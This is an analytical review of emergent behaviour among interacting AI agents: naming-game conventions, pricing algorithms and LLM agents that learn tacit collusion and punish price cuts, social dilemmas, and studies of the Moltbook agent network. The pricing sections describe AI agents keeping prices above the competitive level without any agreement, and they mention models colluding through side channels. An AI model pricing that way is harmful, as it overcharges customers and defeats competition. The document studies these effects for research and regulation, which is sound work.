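Chance explains much of this pattern. If agents make their first choices at random between two words, the share choosing either one typically differs from 50 per cent by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but by only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. A small group can therefore quickly agree on whichever word happened to be chosen more often at first. In a large group these random differences largely cancel out, and a slight but consistent bias in the agents' responses has time to determine the outcome.

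For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term removes agents from memory k when they play again, and the double sum adds those that arrive there from any other encounter. Once all agents agree on either word, the shares stop changing, so full agreement is a fixed point. The researchers tested whether a group would return to agreement after a small disturbance. In most cases, agreement on the favoured word was stable, and sometimes agreement on the other word was too, but groups starting with empty memories reached the favoured one. With Llama and the pair "less" and "more", agreement on neither word was stable, which explains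 why large groups never settled on one.

Bias still grew with group size when memory length, pay-offs and the level of randomness were varied, and when agents also exchanged short explanations. Exchanging explanations produced new biases too, but researchers have not yet established whether it produces the full range of reversals. The pattern may not hold in other settings. In experiments on opinions, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the built-in bias towards one opinion tended to shrink.

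### Pay-offs, training data and loaded names

One objection is that the experimenters gave the agents a reason to agree. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the prompt rewards matching and tells agents to collect points, a combination that had already produced conventions in earlier models. The result therefore doesn't show which conventions agents would form without a score. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may have instructions to get a good deal and a trained tendency to help the seller's agent, but no points for either. So claims about shared habits on OpenAI's message boards, or on Moltbook, a social network for agents, need separate evidence.

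Rewarding pairs for matching doesn't guarantee that a whole group will agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same pay-offs but allowed each of 16 agents to meet only three neighbours. They ran 432 games on eight networks, with agents that remembered two, five or ten encounters. Networks made up of tight clusters kept more competing letters than well-mixed ones. A longer memory made the clustered networks settle into this divided state sooner, but made well-mixed networks settle more slowly. The incentive was the same throughout, so the differences came from who could meet whom and how much they remembered. This is an independent test with another model, unlike *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which reuses the probability tables that Flint and colleagues extracted.

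Another objection is that such games appear in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the prompt ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good move. Fewer predicted that play would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also found a rule in the original code that deletes an agent's other names after a match. They thought this rule made agreement trivial.

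In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argued that the deletion rule is standard in naming games and works only within a pair. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues provide a stronger answer, because groups still agree when agents delete nothing after a match and drop only the oldest encounter when their memory is full.

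On training data, the reply reports that every model the researchers asked answered that it was facing a single opponent. If agents had followed the textbook advice and kept the first name that succeeded, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would not have agreed. Agents relying only on learned knowledge that conventions persist would have kept Q, but the Llama 3.1 group abandoned it for M. These are good reasons to doubt that the models were reciting a known result, but they don't show that training contributed nothing to the agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents' choices fitted a well-known strategy of picking whatever recent partners have chosen most often. A model could have learned this strategy from text about games or from human behaviour in general. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, but concede that such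 a game would also have to be of research interest.

Training may also bias the model towards particular names. Ashery and colleagues repeated the game with pairs of random six-character strings between which the model was initially neutral, and with two differently worded prompts. Collective biases still appeared. The researchers also examined a version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With one pair of random strings, its first choice was almost evenly split, but by the second encounter it chose one string with an average probability of 63 per cent. The bias therefore does not require fine-tuning. These controls rule out a strong initial preference as the only cause, but not a preference from training that appears only after certain histories of interaction.

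### What the designers did and didn't specify

The experimenters designed the incentive to match, the list of names, the random pairing and the memory. They didn't ask for group-wide agreement, but anyone familiar with the naming game would have expected it. They didn't specify the winning name or the group's bias towards it. Pooling isolated agents' first choices wouldn't reproduce the agreement, because 24 agents choosing independently and evenly between two names would all pick the same one about once in eight million attempts. The agreement and the collective bias both depend on the histories that agents create for one another, so the name and the bias are good candidates for interaction-emergence.

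The size of the group affects how arbitrary the chosen name is. *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests for a norm: behaviour becomes more uniform, the uniformity depends on agents' ability to reward or punish each other, and similar groups can end up with different results. It judges that the original naming-game result passes all three, though the third only weakly because of the collective bias. Many of the largest groups in Flint and colleagues' simulations would fail the third test because they choose the same word every time. These groups still need to interact to reach agreement, but the history of a particular game no longer determines which word they agree on.

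A developer could discover such a bias without running a group of live agents, by recording one model's response to every possible memory and simulating the encounters, as Flint and colleagues did. Testing only the model's first choice would miss the bias. The full procedure is practical with two names and five remembered encounters, but ten names would require testing about ten billion possible memories.

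## Prices and cooperation that nobody programmed

In the naming game, two agents that choose the same name both gain, and neither could do better by switching to another. Cooperation is harder for competing sellers. Two petrol stations that both charge a high price earn more than two that compete on price, but either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each would lose more from the other's response than it would gain from a price cut.

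High prices alone don't prove collusion, since two sellers may charge too much simply because neither has discovered that undercutting pays. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore looked at how pricing algorithms respond to a price cut as well as how much they charge. To measure profits, they used an index called the profit gain:

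profit gain = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive).

The competitive profit is what a firm earns when each firm's price is the best reply to the other's in a single round. The monopoly profit is what it earns when the prices maximise the firms' combined profit. If these are 100 and 200, and the firm earns 180, the profit gain is 0.8. The profit gain can't show whether the firms are colluding or have merely failed to compete.

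### How algorithms can learn to punish a price cut

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers may buy from either or from neither. With 100 potential customers, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Each firm earns about 22.3 per round at the competitive price of 1.47 and about 33.7 at the monopoly price of 1.92. If one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66, it earns 41.2 in that round and its rival earns only 20.1. Whether the cut pays overall depends on what the rival does next. The table shows how much three possible sequences are worth to a firm that values profit 10 per cent less for each round it has to wait.

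| What happens after both firms have charged 1.92 | Total value to the first firm |
|---|---|
| It goes on charging 1.92 | 337.5 |
| It cuts its price once, and both charge 1.92 from the next round on | 344.9 |
| It cuts its price once, both charge 1.47 for one round, then both return to 1.92 | 334.6 |

A single round of price war is therefore enough to make the cut unprofitable.

The algorithms start without any of this information. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run value of charging price a in situation s, which here means the two prices of the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm revises the entry it has just used:

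new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profits. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time passes. Punishment can develop roughly as follows:

1. Both algorithms start by choosing almost at random. Each finds that a high price earns little when the rival is charging a low one, so its table comes to favour lower prices after a low price from the rival.
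2. Later, when both are charging a high price, the first algorithm happens to try a lower one and earns more in that round.
3. The second algorithm looks up the new situation in its table, finds that a lower price has the highest entry, and cuts its price too.
4. The first algorithm's cut has now led to a situation with poor prospects. The update passes this low value back to the entry for the cut, which eventually falls below the entry for keeping the price high.
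5. During price wars, both occasionally try higher prices. Moves that lead back to high prices for both earn more, so their entries rise and the wars become short.

Neither table contains a rule about punishment, and the second algorithm only chooses the price with the best estimate. This account is simplified. Calvano and colleagues mainly examined the finished strategies and call for a better understanding of how the algorithms arrive at them.

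### What happened when researchers forced a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. They then studied one combination, with a gain of 0.85, more closely. In about half of its sessions, neither algorithm could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same.

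To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the response made the forced cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a stable level.

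High profits also largely disappeared when punishment was impossible or pointless. Algorithms with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and they made only modest gains. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profits hardly counted, the gain fell to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could be due to the coarse grid of prices. The gain rose slightly when they reduced δ further, probably because δ also affects the speed of learning. Adding competitors weakened collusion but didn't end it. The gain was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

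The researchers also paired trained algorithms with new partners, a test that was missing for Facebook's negotiating bots. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The collusion is a strong candidate for interaction-emergence because nobody specified it and it depended on a particular partner. But training and interaction can't be separated in this case, because the algorithms update their tables while they play.

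The main practical weakness is that the algorithms learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilise. If a round lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, although profits began to rise much earlier.

### Collusion or a failure to compete

Later work by Calvano's group, cited in *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025), calls collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the algorithms have just failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues proved that spurious collusion can occur. Suppose every entry in both tables starts at zero and, by chance, both firms charge the same high price throughout experimentation. The entry for that price is now positive and all the others are still zero, so both firms keep charging it. The same argument works for the competitive price, so luck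 can determine which price the firms settle on. The proof gives a lower limit for the probability of this, but doesn't show how often it happens in practice. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that lead to punishment, so their theory allows for both kinds of collusion.

Other researchers doubt that much can be learned about real markets from Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough didn't collude at all. But too little exploration can't fully explain the results of Calvano and colleagues, because profit gains within the range they tested tended to be highest when exploration was extensive. The review also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, which is a more serious objection.

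*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that many firms use a simpler method. They estimate from past sales how demand depends on their own price, often ignoring competitors' prices, and then charge the price that looks most profitable. The paper proves that if firms start by trying prices in a similar range, they can all end up charging more than the competitive price without communicating or punishing each other. As Calvano and colleagues mention, a program that ignores its competitors is known to underestimate how sensitive its customers are to price. If two shops lower their prices in the same week, for instance, neither attracts many customers from the other, and each may conclude that discounts don't work.

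Customers pay too much whether firms collude or fail to compete, but the remedies differ. A rival with better software could profitably undercut firms that had failed to compete, whereas undercutting the strategies the programs ended up with in Calvano's simulations would nearly always lose money. The forced price cuts are good evidence of collusion in those simulations, but they don't show whether collusion or failure to compete is more common among commercial programs.

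### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The researchers didn't give the agents the demand formula or tell them that their competitor was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

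The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first prompt added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second instead suggested risky or aggressive experiments and included the line "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices and profits were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, prices were substantially higher than with the second, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. With the second, the average profit was 28.6, a profit gain of 0.55.

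The difference doesn't seem to come from the extra information in the second prompt. When the researchers asked agents given each prompt whether a lower price typically sells more, all of them answered yes. It is also hard to predict how a change in wording will affect prices. When Fish and colleagues added to the second prompt that earlier profits are better than later ones, the profit gain hardly changed (0.52), and the agents expressed concern about price wars 1.8 times as often in their plans. The added instruction should have weakened collusion, because it makes future punishment matter less.

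To test whether these written concerns affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. These are small changes in a market where the monopoly price exceeds the cost by 0.92. The researchers also erased the agent's insights in both tests, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

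The evidence for punishment is weaker than in Calvano's experiments. With the first prompt, when the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next round was only about 0.01 lower. With the second prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but it is a correlation in ordinary play, and such mild responses would do little to deter a rival. Interaction also affected prices in another way. Agents with the first prompt charged less against an agent with the second prompt than against one with the first. It remains unclear how much of the agents' caution about price wars comes from training on human writing.

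The tendency persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a profit gain of 0.43. Real agents may also have more ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### German petrol stations

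The best-known evidence from deployed systems concerns older pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, which must report every price change to the authorities in real time. Software that sets prices by machine learning became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

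The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists four measures: how often the station changed its prices each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

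Stations that buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an indirect measure of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. This encouragement should affect a station's decision to adopt without depending on its manager or local conditions. The method would fail if brands that promoted the software also made other changes to their pricing policy at the same time.

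The results changed somewhat between the working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) and the final version. The working paper used three signs of adoption and classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. The table shows how margins (retail price minus wholesale price) changed after adoption.

| Type of station or market | Working paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 0.8 cents per litre higher (9%) | About 15% higher |
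| Adopters with no competitor nearby | No significant change | No increase |
| Two stations, only one adopts | No change | No increase |
| Two stations, both adopt | 3.2 cents per litre higher (38%) | Almost 40% higher (includes markets of three) |

Margins rose only where competing stations both used the software, which suggests that it weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In the working paper, margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one might expect if the algorithms had to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

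These findings are consistent with collusion but don't prove it. The researchers couldn't see the programs or force a price cut to observe the response. They also didn't know whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated prices by pooling the stations' data. Shell had also introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, which could explain rapid responses to price cuts. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

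*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises evidence from other markets. One study found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Another found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. The second result differs from the German one, so software can raise prices in several ways. None of these studies shows what language models do in real markets.

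### Social dilemmas with hundreds of agents

Collusion is cooperation at customers' expense, but in other situations cooperation benefits everyone involved, and the danger is that it will fail. Willis and colleagues examined this danger in the study mentioned earlier, in which language models wrote strategies for groups of up to 256. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 "Collective" strategies, meant to favour the group, and 512 "Selfish" ones, making 9,216 in all. The models described each strategy in words before coding it.

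Every game lasted 20 rounds, and players learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, a player either keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and all the players share them equally. A contributor gets back half a unit of their own contribution in a group of 4, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows unless everyone harvests intensively in the same round, which destroys it for good.

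No model did worst in all three games. In the public goods game, GPT groups with a Selfish majority came close to the lowest possible total, while Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish. In the collective risk game, a good result required about half of Gemini's strategies to be Collective, compared with 45 per cent of GPT's and 40 per cent of Claude's. In the common pool game, Gemini did well in groups of 4 whatever the mix of strategies, but in groups of 64 it achieved only half the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective. Claude and GPT groups with only Collective strategies did well at every size.

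The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users with better results. In the table, 0 per cent is the lowest total that a group can earn and 100 per cent is the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
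| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups do better partly because some consist entirely of Collective players by chance, and these groups earn so much that other users copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of Collective players, and a selfish player in one nearly always has cooperative players to exploit. The selfishness isn't emergent, since the researchers asked for selfish strategies. Its spread to most users in large groups came from the pay-offs and the copying, although anyone familiar with such games would have expected it.

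### Whether tests before deployment can predict group behaviour

Willis and colleagues propose their simulations as an inexpensive check before deployment. Their results also show why testing strategies one at a time isn't enough. They recorded how each strategy responded to all 5,461 possible histories of a short four-player game. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies were the least cooperative by this measure, cooperating 39 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67 and 68 per cent for the other models. Yet Gemini groups were the most robust in that game, because Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more than those of the other models until the final round. The average hides this difference because three-quarters of the possible histories are those just before the final round.

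Gemini's results in the common pool game show that tests on small groups can also mislead. A developer who knows the game, the group size and the strategies can simulate the outcome directly, but only because these strategies are fixed programs.

Pricing agents are harder to test because they change their behaviour as they go. Asking them is of little use. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it wouldn't. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain suspect algorithms and run them in a simulated copy of the market. The test would have to run long enough for collusion to develop. In their own experiment, newly matched algorithms at first looked fairly competitive, with a profit gain of only 0.20, and colluded only later.

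## Moltbook: whether a social network changes its AI members

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its members have no assigned task, unlike the agents in the experiments on names and prices. They write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, much as people do on Reddit. Humans are supposed only to watch. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and writing manifestos against humanity. Several groups of researchers have since collected the posts, and some have tested whether taking part changed the agents.

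### How agents post and what they remember

Moltbook's members run on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an agent on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a text file and tells it to join Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then installs instructions from Moltbook to add the site to its "heartbeat", a list of jobs that OpenClaw works through at regular intervals. At each heartbeat, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. It then stops until the next heartbeat. The interval was originally four hours or more, but the site cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

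Researchers disagree about what agents remember between visits. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents have no persistent memory across sessions, whereas *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. OpenClaw can manage files on its owner's computer, so an agent could keep notes, but whether it did presumably depended on how its owner had set it up. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts, so many agents may never have learned how others reacted to theirs.

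### Registered and active members

Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents in early February, and Li and colleagues put the number at about 2.6 million later that month. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. In early October, the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen agents a day were writing for the first time.

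The security company Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agent profiles, nearly all with one agent each. Both findings can be true if most of the mass-registered agents never posted. But the X accounts may not all have separate owners, since the typical one had no followers and 98.8 per cent still used the default picture.

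Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook. Meta hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, and did not disclose the price, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Curry thought it was unclear whether the site would stay open (*Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands*, 2026), but agents were still posting there seven months later.

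### Much interaction, little mutual influence

Li and colleagues define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, "beyond intrinsic semantic drift or exogenous variation". This definition excludes cases where an agent would have moved on to new subjects without the interaction, or where many agents start discussing the same piece of news.

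The researchers analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. After the first few days, the average embedding of one day's posts was almost identical to that of any other day (similarity close to 1), although individual posts had little in common.

A stable average may look like a community settling on shared concerns, but agents that never read each other would produce one too. Suppose that two posts typically have a similarity of s, and that each day brings N posts drawn independently from the same mixture. The similarity between two daily averages is then about

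s / [s + (1 − s)/N].

If s is 0.1, this gives 0.53 for 10 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook grew from a few dozen posts a day to many thousands in its first week, so its averages would have become steadier even if the agents had not influenced each other.

Other measures showed no sign that the agents were converging. New phrases of one to five words kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing. Posts did not cluster more tightly over time. Most agents changed little between the first and second halves of their posts, and those that did change did not tend to move towards the site's average.

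To test whether agents learned from votes, Li and colleagues took an agent's posts in batches of, for example, ten. Suppose its three best-rated posts were about gardening and its three worst-rated about cryptocurrency. If the agent learned from this, its next ten posts should be closer to the gardening posts and further from the others. The researchers calculated

net progress = change in distance from the worst-rated posts − change in distance from the best-rated posts,

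which is positive for an agent that learns. They then shuffled the votes within each batch and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero.

They tested the influence of other agents in a similar way, by checking whether an agent's posts became more like another post after the agent commented on it. The change was again around zero, about the same as for random posts from the same day.

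These two tests are the most convincing part of the study because they include a null model, but they mainly concern prolific accounts. With batches of 20 posts, the size the researchers give as an example, a full comparison before and after a comment requires 40 posts, and the average author had written between seven and eight. Some prolific accounts were plainly spam. Two of them, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote 18 per cent of all comments in the data. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li identifies both as part of a group of four accounts that often commented on the same posts, typically 12 seconds apart.

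No agents became lasting leaders either. A few received far more attention than the rest on any given day, but they were different agents from one day to the next. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Fifteen of the posts received comments, but only one received valid recommendations, and those conflicted.

### Shallow exchanges and the checklist behind them

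Agents can hardly influence each other if they don't hold conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. If one agent had replied to another, the chance that the other had ever replied to it was only about 20 per cent, compared with 30 to 70 per cent on some human networks. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates accounted for 16 per cent of all messages.

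Conversation remained rare over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined. In 85.6 per cent of discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. A program trained to recognise arguments classified 64.6 per cent of comments as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing what they answered.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of this to the checklist, which they traced through archived copies. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote it to make answering replies an agent's first priority and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell by 48 per cent. The share of discussions in which the post's author took part barely changed, from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent, but only four days of data were available after the rewrite. The site's instructions clearly affected how much agents posted, but their effect on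 conversation is less certain.

The original checklist for agents didn't include returning to their own posts, which at least partly explains the shallowness. The shallowness is therefore poor evidence of what agents would do on a site that encouraged them to talk.

### Rewards and complaints

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed about 148,000 agents until the end of February and concluded that they responded strongly to social rewards. The study calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its highest-rated one. This share was about 60 per cent for the agents with the most karma (a running total of the approval they had received) and about 35 per cent for those in the middle of the karma ranking.

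Much of this difference could arise by chance. If the highest-rated post falls at random among an agent's n posts, the share that comes after it is on average

(n − 1) / 2n,

or 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 49 per cent for one with fifty. Agents with very little karma had often written only a few posts, so a low share is what one would expect of them even if votes had no effect. The excess over 50 per cent among popular agents does need another explanation. It could be a response to rewards, but posts may also have attracted more votes while the site was new.

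The researchers also found that 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their profile descriptions after their highest-rated post than before it. But agents drifted from their descriptions anyway during their first week, and the main analysis doesn't compare the result with shuffled votes. The change may therefore reflect drift that the definition of socialisation excludes.

There is better evidence that agents reacted to each other's conduct. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts, 96 per cent of the day's total, to create units of a token called mbc-20. Such posts appeared in 47 of 160 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the token in the 160 submolts, of which 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a format for computer data). Some came from submolts that the token posts had never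 reached.

Feng and colleagues call this the enforcement of norms, but they don't show that complaints made anyone stop. Agents almost never downvoted comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. They also found that daily cryptocurrency posts in the largest submolt fell by 83 per cent after Moltbook's instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion there. Other posts declined too, so cryptocurrency's share fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent.

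### Telling human influence from agent behaviour

People could tell their agents what to write, and for the first few days a security flaw even let outsiders post under any agent's name. The estimate of human influence in *The Moltbook Illusion*, mentioned earlier, rests on the assumption that an agent left to its heartbeat posts at fairly regular intervals. For each author it calculates

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

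An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.16. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.5. The paper classifies scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and the rest in between. The other 82 per cent of all authors had too few posts to classify.

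Nobody knows which posts people prompted, so the main check on the method relies on an unplanned shutdown. The security flaw forced the site offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. The paper attributes this to closely supervised agents coming back first. But it also reports an unusually high share of agents with regular timing over the following days, which it attributes to their not needing manual reconnection. These explanations conflict, which weakens the check.

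The change of heartbeat on 5 February causes another problem because it fell within the two weeks that the paper covers. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, with ten gaps of four hours followed by forty of half an hour, would score 1.17 and count as human-influenced even if nobody had intervened. Scripts can also post irregularly. Among the 100 most active long-lasting agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing, but their typical gaps of less than four minutes suggest automation. A person can also schedule posts at regular times. The figure of 54.8 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

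The paper also identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted publicity, and compared how common the themes were before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Probable origin, according to the paper | Share of posts before and after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Human; first account irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% |
| "Crustafarianism", a religion based on crustaceans | Human; first account irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% |
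| Cryptocurrency promotion | Human; first account irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 |
| Manifestos against humanity | Human; first account's timing in between | 0.43% → 0.06% |
| Talk of "my human" | The site's own instructions | 17.2% → 4.4% |
| Secret languages | Unclear | 0.75% → 0.48% |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and the phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The declines are weaker evidence of human origin. "My human" fell further than three of the four themes that the paper attributes to people, so novelty wearing off or a change in membership could explain much of the pattern. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

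### Why human-like statistics prove little

De Marzo and colleagues compared more than 4 million posts with earlier findings about human networks. As on Reddit, a few posts attracted very large discussions while most attracted little attention, and a few submolts received most of the posts. A discussion's growth rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as it does on Twitter. However, a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow in proportion to comments. In the launch period, the number of comments per post followed a power law, a pattern often reported for human networks, but over eight months a different curve fitted better.

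Moltbook's aggregate similarities to human networks don't show that its members influenced each other, because simpler processes can produce the same statistics. If a few owners run scripts that post every few seconds and most let their agents post once or twice, activity will be very unequal even if no agent reads another's posts. The site's ranking adds to the inequality by showing popular posts to more agents, which then comment on them.

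Holtz makes a similar point about short paths between members. Two agents in the reply network were on average fewer than three steps apart, about as close as on Facebook. But a single account that comments on everyone's posts puts all the posters within two steps of each other, even if none of them reads the comments.

Part of the pattern De Marzo and colleagues found comes from how they measured it. They compared a discussion's growth in each half-hour with its size so far. If a post receives exactly one comment every half-hour, the total rises from 1 to 2, then to 3 and 4, so it grows by 100, 50 and 33 per cent. The growth rate falls in inverse proportion to the post's age, even though interest in the post hasn't faded. The decline on Moltbook was somewhat steeper than this, so interest probably did fade, but the resemblance to Twitter is less remarkable than it seems.

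Agents may also just copy what they see. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reproduced the main collective patterns of another agent population using copying models with one adjustable parameter each. Copying is a form of interaction, but it doesn't require an agent to learn anything or behave differently the next day.

### How the findings fit together

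The studies cover different periods, and even a basic measure such as how often agents returned each other's comments varied greatly between them.

| Study | Data from the launch until | Agents in the data | Links between agents that ran both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 8 February | At least 38,830 | Not reported |
| Ning Li | 10 February | 55,932 | 1.1% |
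| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 120,852 | 3.3% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 184,909 | Not reported |

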